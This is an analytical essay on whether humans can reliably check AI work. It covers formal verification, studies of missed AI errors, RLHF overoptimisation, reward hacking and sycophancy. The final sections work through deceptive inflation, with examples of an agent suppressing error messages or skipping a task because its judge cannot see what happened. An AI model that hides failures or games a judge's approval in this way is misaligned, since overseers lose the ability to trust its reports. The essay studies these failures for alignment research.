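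He replied to the critics that if a system must have some property to be safe, and nobody can check for it, then being able to check everything else does not make delegation safe. The properties he thinks may be impossible to check include whether the system deceives strategically and whether it builds other AIs. A critic answered that catching simpler forms of deception would warn developers that their training produces deception, and they could then stop and change the training. This warning helps only if the simple forms appear before the dangerous ones.

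Wentworth acknowledges that testing his view properly would take expensive studies of many products, and he offers none. Leike accepts that the pattern exists in some markets. Food supplements often lack the advertised ingredients or benefits, because a buyer would need a laboratory to find out. The two disagree about how common such cases are, and neither has the data to settle the question.

If checking an answer is easier than producing it, that is enough to settle whether to delegate the work. A buyer who overlooks a few flaws still ends up with a better refrigerator than someone who tries to build one. But when a system could do serious harm, people also need to know whether the result is good enough to use. For that, the check must be reliable, not just easier than producing the answer.

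### Proofs in mathematics and software

Mathematics supplied a nearly perfect case for the optimists in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn n complex numbers into n others using only polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible close to a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

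- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, for example, the third coordinate of the output is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Because different points share the same output, the map is not reversible and the conjecture is false.

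The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), describes the counterexample as extremely quick to verify. But he considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map, because more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, while a general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, and other computer-checked versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

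A counterexample is about the easiest kind of mathematical result to check. A proof that the conjecture holds in two dimensions, where it remains open, would have to cover every possible map. Such proofs can be very long. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Claude has since produced the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer can check, writing 13 million lines in the language Lean over 11 days. Formalising a new result can be even quicker. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a Lean version followed the next day.

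Nobody has to read the 13 million lines, because a proof checker can check them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. This is true regardless of the proof author's capabilities or goals. People still have to check that the computer verified the right theorem, but Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2.

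A one-line theorem can rarely capture everything people want from a program. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions from 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB and within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is an unusually convenient property to prove because almost everyone can agree that a program should not crash. But a library could meet the requirement and still produce the wrong output, for example by decoding every image upside down. People also have to judge whether the machine model matches the computers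 that will run the code.

The specification gap is the difference between what someone proved and what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, illustrate it with one of Anthropic's software tools. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had a Claude model translate the tool into formal mathematics and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does formal verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run cannot yet establish whether the code is correct. The model can show a programmer a bug, but correctness depends on a description of what the code should do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

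In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, an "ensures" clause states what must be true of a program's result. The model made ten attempts at each of 164 short programming problems, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" clause, so the verifier had no general condition on the result to prove. Only 1.9% had an "ensures" clause that referred to a separately defined specification.

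These figures partly reflect the set-up. Vempaty and colleagues were reproducing an earlier method whose example prompt also has no condition on the result, and a condition written directly into the program can be meaningful. Their own, stricter system requires every part of a program to refer to a specification, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another still failed tests withheld from the system.

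One of their examples shows how a verified program can be wrong. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification, so the verifier correctly accepts it. Some failures on the hidden tests may have had causes other than a poor specification, but the tests could expose the failures only because somebody had worked out the right results independently.

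Reading a specification is often less work than reading the program, but writing one may not save any work. Wentworth thinks that expressing what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, even if he understood what he wanted well enough. An AI can write the specification too, but then somebody has to check it.

### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

Most work has no formal specification, but a critic can still give a judge something like a certificate by pointing to a particular flaw that the judge can confirm. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether language models could write such critiques. They trained models to criticise answers, mainly summaries of what a text says on a given topic, and compared how well the same model could produce a good answer, tell good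 answers from bad ones, and write a critique that helps a person see what is wrong.

If a model recognises bad answers better than it avoids writing them, evaluation is easier than generation for the model too. If it recognises more flaws than it explains, it has knowledge that the judge is not getting. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into critiques. The study also found that larger models' outputs were harder to critique, though these models wrote more helpful critiques and on most tasks were better at criticising their own work. An answer may be harder to critique because it has fewer flaws or because its remaining flaws are harder to see, in which case an unaided judge would be more likely to miss them.

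Later that year, Leike wrote that the gap between recognising and explaining was surprisingly small. His team had since struggled to produce a clean example of it, either on toy tasks or on a set of programming problems built for the purpose. He still worried that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

The models in these experiments are four years old, and people could do the tasks reasonably well, so the size of the gap then is a poor guide to its size now. The gap also leaves out any flaw that the model does not recognise, because the method compares what a model recognises with what it explains. Better models would not remove this limitation, since a model with no gap could still miss the same mistakes as its judge.

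### Certificates, checkers and specifications

Checking is reliably easier than producing when the work comes with a certificate, people have a checker they can trust, and they agree on the specification. The cases from 2026 meet these conditions to different degrees, and a research plan or a policy forecast meets few of them:

| Work | Certificate | Checker | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | A formula and three points | Short calculation | The conjecture |
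| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | 13 million lines of proof | Proof checker | One line |
| No-crash proofs for libraries | Formal proof | Proof checker | Agreed but narrow |
| Research plan | None | Experts, who often disagree | Vague |
| Policy forecast | None in advance | The eventual outcome | Clear if well worded |

Parts of a research plan are easy to check. A reviewer can find out whether the cited results exist, whether the budget adds up and whether the proposed experiment could prove the hypothesis wrong. A plan can pass all of these checks and still not be worth doing, because its worth depends on results that nobody has yet. Baig and colleagues found that experts often disagree about whether a plan is worth doing. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* says that some parts of alignment research are also easier to evaluate than others. Step 3 of Leike's argument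 may therefore be true of only some alignment research.

A policy forecast can specify exactly what would count as correct, but the evidence may be years away, and a single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose that events of some type happen 80% of the time, and that one forecaster always puts the chance at 80% and another at 70%. Under the usual score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the better forecaster leads by an average of 0.01 per event, but the lead on each event has a standard deviation of about 0.08. It takes roughly 250 independent events before the expected lead is twice its standard error. Few people make that many comparable forecasts about policy, and a forecast of what a law would do if it passed can't be scored if the law doesn't pass.

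More capable AI systems will probably help most with certificates, by writing longer proofs and finding flaws that people can confirm. They can also draft specifications, but only people can decide whether a draft describes what they want.

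## How often do people miss the errors of AI systems?

Researchers can count the errors that judges miss by planting errors themselves or by relying on someone better placed than the judges to find them. Both methods become harder as the work becomes more advanced, so most available figures come from small tasks with clear answers.

GPQA, the test of doctoral-level science mentioned earlier, shows roughly how far capable outsiders fall short of specialists. David Rein and colleagues, who published it in 2023, gave its four-option questions to two groups. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the question's field got 65% right, or 74% leaving out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use anything on the web except AI assistants. Random guessing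 would get 25% right on average. If people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the options, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%.

Nobody in that exercise judged an AI's answers. Suppose an outsider judges a model by answering each question alone and rejecting any answer that differs from their own. If the outsider's mistakes are independent of the model's and spread evenly over the wrong options, the outsider would reject 78% of the model's wrong answers and 66% of its right ones, so this method would barely distinguish between them. An expert using the same method would reject 88% of the wrong answers and 35% of the right ones. A real judge would also see the model's reasoning, which could help or mislead them.

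Question writers earned bonuses for questions that other experts could answer and outsiders could not, which partly explains the gap between the two groups. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary scientific questions.

### Programmers and silent defects

Code allows a more direct test because researchers can establish whether a given line is right. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. The programmers read short functions, each with an assertion that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a function's result lacks a property it should have. Half the assertions were wrong. The programmers averaged a little over two minutes per item and accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence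 averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

Reviewers with these rates would be a weak filter. If 10% of a model's assertions were wrong, about 7% of the assertions they accepted would still be wrong, and they would have rejected a quarter of the correct assertions.

On some items, a large majority was wrong. For example, one function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4 it required the result 1, 1 instead of 1. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it. This is a systematic error as defined earlier.

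Plain-English explanations of the assertions did not help, contrary to what Kaufman and Murali had expected. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were right 54% of the time, against 63% with no explanation, and they felt more confident. Only the comparison with complete explanations was statistically significant for accuracy. The researchers chose functions for which a model had produced at least one plausible wrong assertion, so the 51% describes how people handle such cases and doesn't show how often they meet them.

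Unlike those programmers, who knew which line to examine, the 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* had to work out for themselves where to look. Each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks and handed in the result when satisfied. On two tasks the agent delivered correct code, on two its code failed the checks supplied with the task, and on the other two its code passed the checks but contained a silent defect that the researchers had planted. The researchers warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

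In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). They then saw how their first three solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). Over both rounds, they missed 43 of 71.

One task shows what a successful check required. The agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The researchers traced how far each participant got:

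| What happened in the 43 misses | Number |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A test aimed at a different risk | 5 |
| A test that exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Few of the 43 misses happened because people didn't look at all. In 28 of them, people looked but didn't find the error, mostly because they made only a general check and never asked what in particular could be wrong. Asking the agent to "check" its own code also counted as a general check. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not understand it.

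The improvement in the second round is consistent with this. About 91% of people did additional checks in each round, while the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Seeing their earlier failures may have taught them what to look for, but everyone saw those results, so practice could also explain some of the gain.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went to fixing it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Kaufman and Murali found no such benefit from experience. Experience may help more with deciding where to look than with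 reading one line, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

It is hard to say whether people at work would do better or worse than this. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, far more than a programmer would normally tolerate, which should have put participants on guard. That effect may be brief, since they caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though just six people contributed to the second figure. Participants may also have been less careful because the work was not their own and little depended on it. The average also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the detection rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refunds task.

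### Clinicians

The lowest detection rate comes from medicine. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of its hallucinations (statements the model had made up), and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher. Ashoo, a physician, warns against applying the result to experienced doctors.

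A made-up fact is also something a clinician could, in principle, look up. Ashoo separates three things a doctor has to verify: that the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, that the model has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. A model can get every citation right and still recommend the wrong treatment. Ashoo finds little direct evidence on how often doctors notice this kind of error.

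Other medical trials measured how much AI errors hurt people's performance, not how often people detected them. In the trial mentioned earlier, 44 AI-trained physicians worked through six invented cases with optional access to GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for one group, which scored 76%, while the other group scored 90%. About 70% of the participants consulted the model. If its advice affected only those who read it, the errors lowered their scores by about 20 points, rather than the 14-point gap between the groups. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made the diagnoses of 111 novice medical students less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement.

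In both trials, the AI advised physicians who were making a diagnosis. A physician may notice one error and accept another, or reject the advice and still get the diagnosis wrong, so the share of errors missed cannot be calculated from the scores.

### Teachers who could see the error

A judge can also notice an error and let it stand. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) designed an experiment in which the error took almost no skill to detect. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with each of its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. That grade was always three points off, because the exercise had either four right answers, worth 8 points, or one, worth 2. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. Each teacher then gave their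 own grade.

The teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague only when the proposed grade was too harsh. In that case, their grades ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair one when the proposal was attributed to a colleague and 1.58 points when it was attributed to an AI. Adjusting for differences between the teachers widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.30 points, which is the 22% that Goulas and colleagues report. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference (1.93 points for a colleague, 1.81 for an AI).

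The effect of the label is small compared with the errors that remained. Even when teachers thought a colleague had proposed the harsh grade, which was three points off, their final grades were still off by nearly half that much on average, although they could have read the correct grade off the page. Some of them may not have accepted that each answer was worth two points. Every teacher saw a proposed grade, so the study does not show how they would have graded without one.

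Teachers who left the harsh AI grade unchanged tended to see the AI as competent. Goulas and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since they asked about competence only after the grading. The teachers also had little reason to be thorough, because the incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. The experiment measures willingness to overrule a grade, so the 22% is not a rate of undetected errors.

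### Mathematicians and flawed proofs

Some of the best-qualified judges of current models' work are research mathematicians. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, collects problems that researchers have solved but not published, so that no model can have seen the solutions. It released the first ten in February 2026, and OpenAI published attempts at all of them on 14 February. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six were likely to be correct, based on feedback from experts. The attempt at Problem 2 was one of the six.

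Scientific American reported that mathematicians almost immediately pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six proofs that OpenAI had thought likely to be correct. The magazine described most of the submissions people sent in as "very convincing nonsense". Six days after publishing its attempts, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, after official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, it now believed its proof for problem 2 was incorrect. It still thought the other five had a high chance of being right.

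The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI does not say who had read the proof of problem 2 or how closely, and a quick favourable opinion involves less checking than a referee's report. It still shows that a flawed proof could look right to well-informed people for a while, and that a larger group of specialists who had the official solution could correct them within days.

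The second round, in June, was more formal. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch* how 30 specialists refereed 39 solutions from four AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. At least two referees graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it, and the referees met in person over two days. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. One solution took a new approach that impressed the referees.

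They repeatedly complained in their reports that the AI solutions tended to give routine steps in meticulous detail but treat the hardest ones only briefly. Sometimes the solutions offered just an assertion that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or a citation to a paper that did not contain it. This is awkward for readers because the long, careful passages in a human proof usually cover the difficult steps. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

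The exercise does not show how often the referees missed errors, because nobody better placed to judge checked the proofs they accepted. Later work treats their reports as ground truth. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests automatic proof checkers on 16 of the solutions, 13 of them flawed, in which the referees had identified 24 errors. A checker would lose marks for finding a real error that every referee had missed.

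*QED* (2026) reports that an AI verifier built on GPT-5.5 examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and that specialists in the relevant fields then accepted all 17. Even if the specialists made no mistakes, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 16% among the proofs the verifier accepts. A proof also counted as a success if the verifier and a specialist overlooked the same gap.

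### Errors that people still catch

The First Proof referees also supply some of the best evidence in favour of human judges. The academic teams had programmed their systems to check citations, but the referees still found many failures. For instance, several solutions to one problem borrowed phrasing, terminology and even labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it. On another problem, in metric geometry, the referees found no substantial progress in any of the four attempts, although these were presented confidently.

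People can also correct an AI judge. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a version of Claude Opus flagged 29 AI-written proofs as wrong, and two mathematically trained authors confirmed 26 of these judgments and overturned 3. In those three, the AI had objected to a missing case because a published human proof covered it, although the statement to be proved did not require it. The two authors had the AI's analysis in front of them, so this tested whether they could catch false alarms and is much weaker evidence about errors the AI had missed.

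The comparison can also favour people working without AI. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the three kinds of team assessed whether published results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. AI-led teams did worst, and AI-assisted teams did not beat human-only teams. The errors were in other researchers' work, so the result concerns skill at reviewing in general rather than at reviewing AI.

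In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants missed most of the silent defects, but they readily identified faulty code when a failed check and a comment drew attention to it.

### Older models and current ones

Nearly all the miss rates come from models well behind today's best, or from errors that no model made. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the assertions, and GPT-4o wrote the hallucinations. Researchers planted the silent defects and the wrong grades. The evidence on current models comes mainly from mathematics. In First Proof's third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved 9, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A system using Claude Opus 5.5 solved 3 and declined to submit an answer to 5 others.

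That restraint made sense under the rules. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page or an openly incomplete proof scored zero. The scoring penalized the systems for wasting experts' time on bad proofs. But the scores again depend on the referees' verdicts being correct, and a problem still counted as solved if its solution had small, easily repaired errors.

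The older miss rates may not apply to newer models. The mistakes that remain in a better model's work may be harder to see, which would raise the miss rate. Fewer errors can still get through if the model makes far fewer of them. If a model's error rate falls from 20% to 2% while the share that judges miss rises from 50% to 80%, undetected errors per 100 answers drop from 10 to 1.6. Progress is also slower on some kinds of error than on others. Ashoo cites a study of medical assessments in which only 60% to 65% of claims had supporting evidence across three models, from GPT-3.5 to the much later GPT-5.

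In mathematics, at least, researchers can measure what expert referees miss. Referees could judge a set of AI-written proofs, and a model could then translate the accepted ones into Lean. If the model failed to translate a proof, the proof might contain a gap that the referees missed. The model might also repair a gap without flagging the change, so someone would have to compare the two versions at the steps where the original gives the least detail.

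## What does training do with a judge's mistakes?

Miss rates like those describe fixed collections of answers, but in training the answers change in response to the judges' verdicts. Whenever a judge approves a wrong answer, training makes answers of that kind a little more likely, so an error that judges miss only occasionally can become one that the model makes regularly.

How far this goes depends on how hard training pushes towards approval. Developers who use RLHF usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as in InstructGPT, so training maximises

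average approval − β × KL(new model, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero if they have not moved. β sets the price of moving, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible solution:

new probability of an output = old probability × exp(approval/β) / Z,

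where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) has a short proof. The quantity that training maximises equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this solution. Z does not depend on the new model, and the divergence is zero only when the new model is the solution, so every other model does worse.

In the Bayesian reading, the starting model is a prior belief about what to say, and the judge's approval is the evidence that updates it. The formula gives a judgment the same weight whether or not the judge understood the answer.

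### A worked example

Suppose 60% of the starting model's answers are correct, 30% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but persuasive. Judges approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones, and 90% of the persuasive wrong ones. Judges might approve persuasive wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones because the truth is sometimes complicated.

With β = 0.2, the weights are exp(0.8/0.2) ≈ 54.6 for correct answers, exp(0.1/0.2) ≈ 1.65 for plain errors and exp(0.9/0.2) ≈ 90.0 for persuasive ones. Multiplying by the old shares gives 32.8, 0.49 and 9.0, which add up to about 42.3. Dividing by that total gives the new shares, 77.5%, 1.2% and 21.3%. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

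| Training | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Average approval | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 60% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 69.8% | 17.3% | 12.9% | 69% | 44% |
| β = 0.26 | 78.2% | 2.6% | 19.1% | 80% | 80% |
| β = 0.2 | 77.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 81% | 86% |
| β = 0.05 | 44.8% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 86% | 90% |

At β = 0.2 the model is much more accurate, but the judges now accept 86% of its wrong answers, up from 30%, although their skill has not changed. Training has removed nearly all the errors they could see, so about 95% of the remaining errors are persuasive ones.

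The verdicts are also no longer useful as a check. Before training, an approved answer was right 80% of the time and a rejected one 30% of the time. At β = 0.2 the figures are 76% and 83%, so a rejected answer is slightly more likely to be right than an approved one. Bowkis and colleagues expect something similar in AI-written safety research, where optimising for approval would shift the errors towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

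At β = 0.05, correct answers fall to 45%, below where they started. This happens late because a gap in approval between two kinds of answer multiplies the odds of the preferred kind by exp(gap/β). The large gap between correct answers and plain errors has most of its effect early. The small gap between persuasive errors and correct answers multiplies the odds of a persuasive error by only 1.65 at β = 0.2, but by 7.4 at β = 0.05. So training mostly removes plain errors at first, and later replaces correct answers with persuasive errors.

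A developer who watched only average approval would miss the turning point and think training was still going well. Each kind of answer becomes more common only while its own approval rate is above the average. Correct answers therefore become more common until average approval reaches their own rate of 80%, at β ≈ 0.26, and then become less common. Average approval keeps rising towards 90%, the level it would reach if every answer were a persuasive error. To notice the problem, somebody has to compare a sample of answers with reference answers.

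*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Training makes a trait more common exactly when, among the starting model's outputs, the trait correlates positively with exp(approval/β). Under weak optimisation, this means the trait becomes more common if outputs with it have higher average approval than outputs without it. In the example, wrong answers start with 30% approval on average and correct ones with 80%, so mild training reduces errors. Strong optimisation gives most weight to the outputs with the highest approval rates, which include the persuasive errors, and once β drops below about 0.07 the model makes more errors than before training. A successful mild run is therefore poor evidence that a stronger one would be safe.

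Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction to the reward that keeps a trait from growing. For sycophancy, the correction penalises agreeing with the user, which a developer can usually detect. A similar penalty on persuasive errors would require someone who can recognise them, and that person could help the judges directly instead.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace its modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the worked example, the approval rate starts out as a good measure of correctness, with a correlation of 0.75 across the starting model's answers. After training at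 β = 0.2, the correlation is −0.28.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, possibly at random. A true reward function and a proxy for it are hackable if there are two policies such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

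Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, because it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

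Almost no proxy is unhackable once policies may choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is indifferent between all policies. Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so if two reward functions make different trade-offs and neither is indifferent, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

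This is a demanding standard. Suppose better judges approve 80% of correct answers, 70% of persuasive errors and 10% of plain errors. They prefer correct answers to both kinds of error, but their approval is still hackable. A policy that always gives persuasive errors earns 70% approval and is never right, while one that gives correct answers and plain errors equally often earns 45% and is right half the time. Training on these judges' approval would still move towards correct answers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

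*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers fear. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the starting policy, and optimising it must leave true reward lower than at the start. The model at β = 0.05 meets this definition, but the model at β = 0.2 does not, even though its errors are already much harder to catch. A system can therefore become too capable for its judges to evaluate reliably without reward hacking in this sense.

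### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward rises and falls as optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

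The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and on the reward model. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

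Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped improving the answers. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy is real, so quality still rises, though more slowly than the proxy does.

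Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. The KL penalty only stopped the process earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. They also expected their GPT-3-based models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

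Two later papers extend these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so leaving out the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the highest achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score is proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 41%.

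The main limitation of the original experiment for studying weak judges is that its judge is right by definition. The curves show a reward model diverging from the judge's approval, and Gao and colleagues say that they do not capture the further gap between the labels and what people want. The worked example has the opposite set-up, with a reward that predicts approval perfectly, and accuracy still rises and then falls.

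### Judges who see only part of what happened

The worked example assumes that judges like some wrong answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives such mistakes from missing information. In the paper, the judge sees only a record of what an AI agent did, forms a belief about what might have happened, and rates the record by the average value of those possibilities. Training then maximises how good the agent's behaviour looks to the judge, which may differ from how good it is.

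The overestimation error is the amount by which the judge's estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error goes up, and the behaviour looks better to the judge.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error goes down, and the behaviour is actually worse.

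As with the robot hand, deceptive inflation requires no intent. In one example, an agent has earned 1 point for installing a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages, but hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the judge cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

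Suppose the judge considers these equally likely. The judge then values a silent log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2 and an open failure at −4. If the installation succeeds half the time, the judge values suppressing errors at 4.5 on average and reporting them at 3.5. Suppressing errors is actually worth only 3, so training selects the worse option. To prevent this, the judge would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

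More suspicion is not always the answer. In another example, the agent has installed Python and can try to add NumPy, a package for numerical work, again with a 50% chance of success. By default the log records only errors, so a success looks the same as no attempt. The agent can choose a long log that records successes too, but the judge dislikes reading it, which costs a point. With the example's rewards, the three options are worth:

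| Agent's behaviour | True value | To a judge 90% sure that silence means success | To a judge 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to install, default log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Try to install, long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Neither judge gets the best behaviour from training. The agent learns to skip the work when the judge is trusting, which is called deceptive inflation. When the judge is suspicious, it does the work but produces a log that nobody wants, which is called overjustification.

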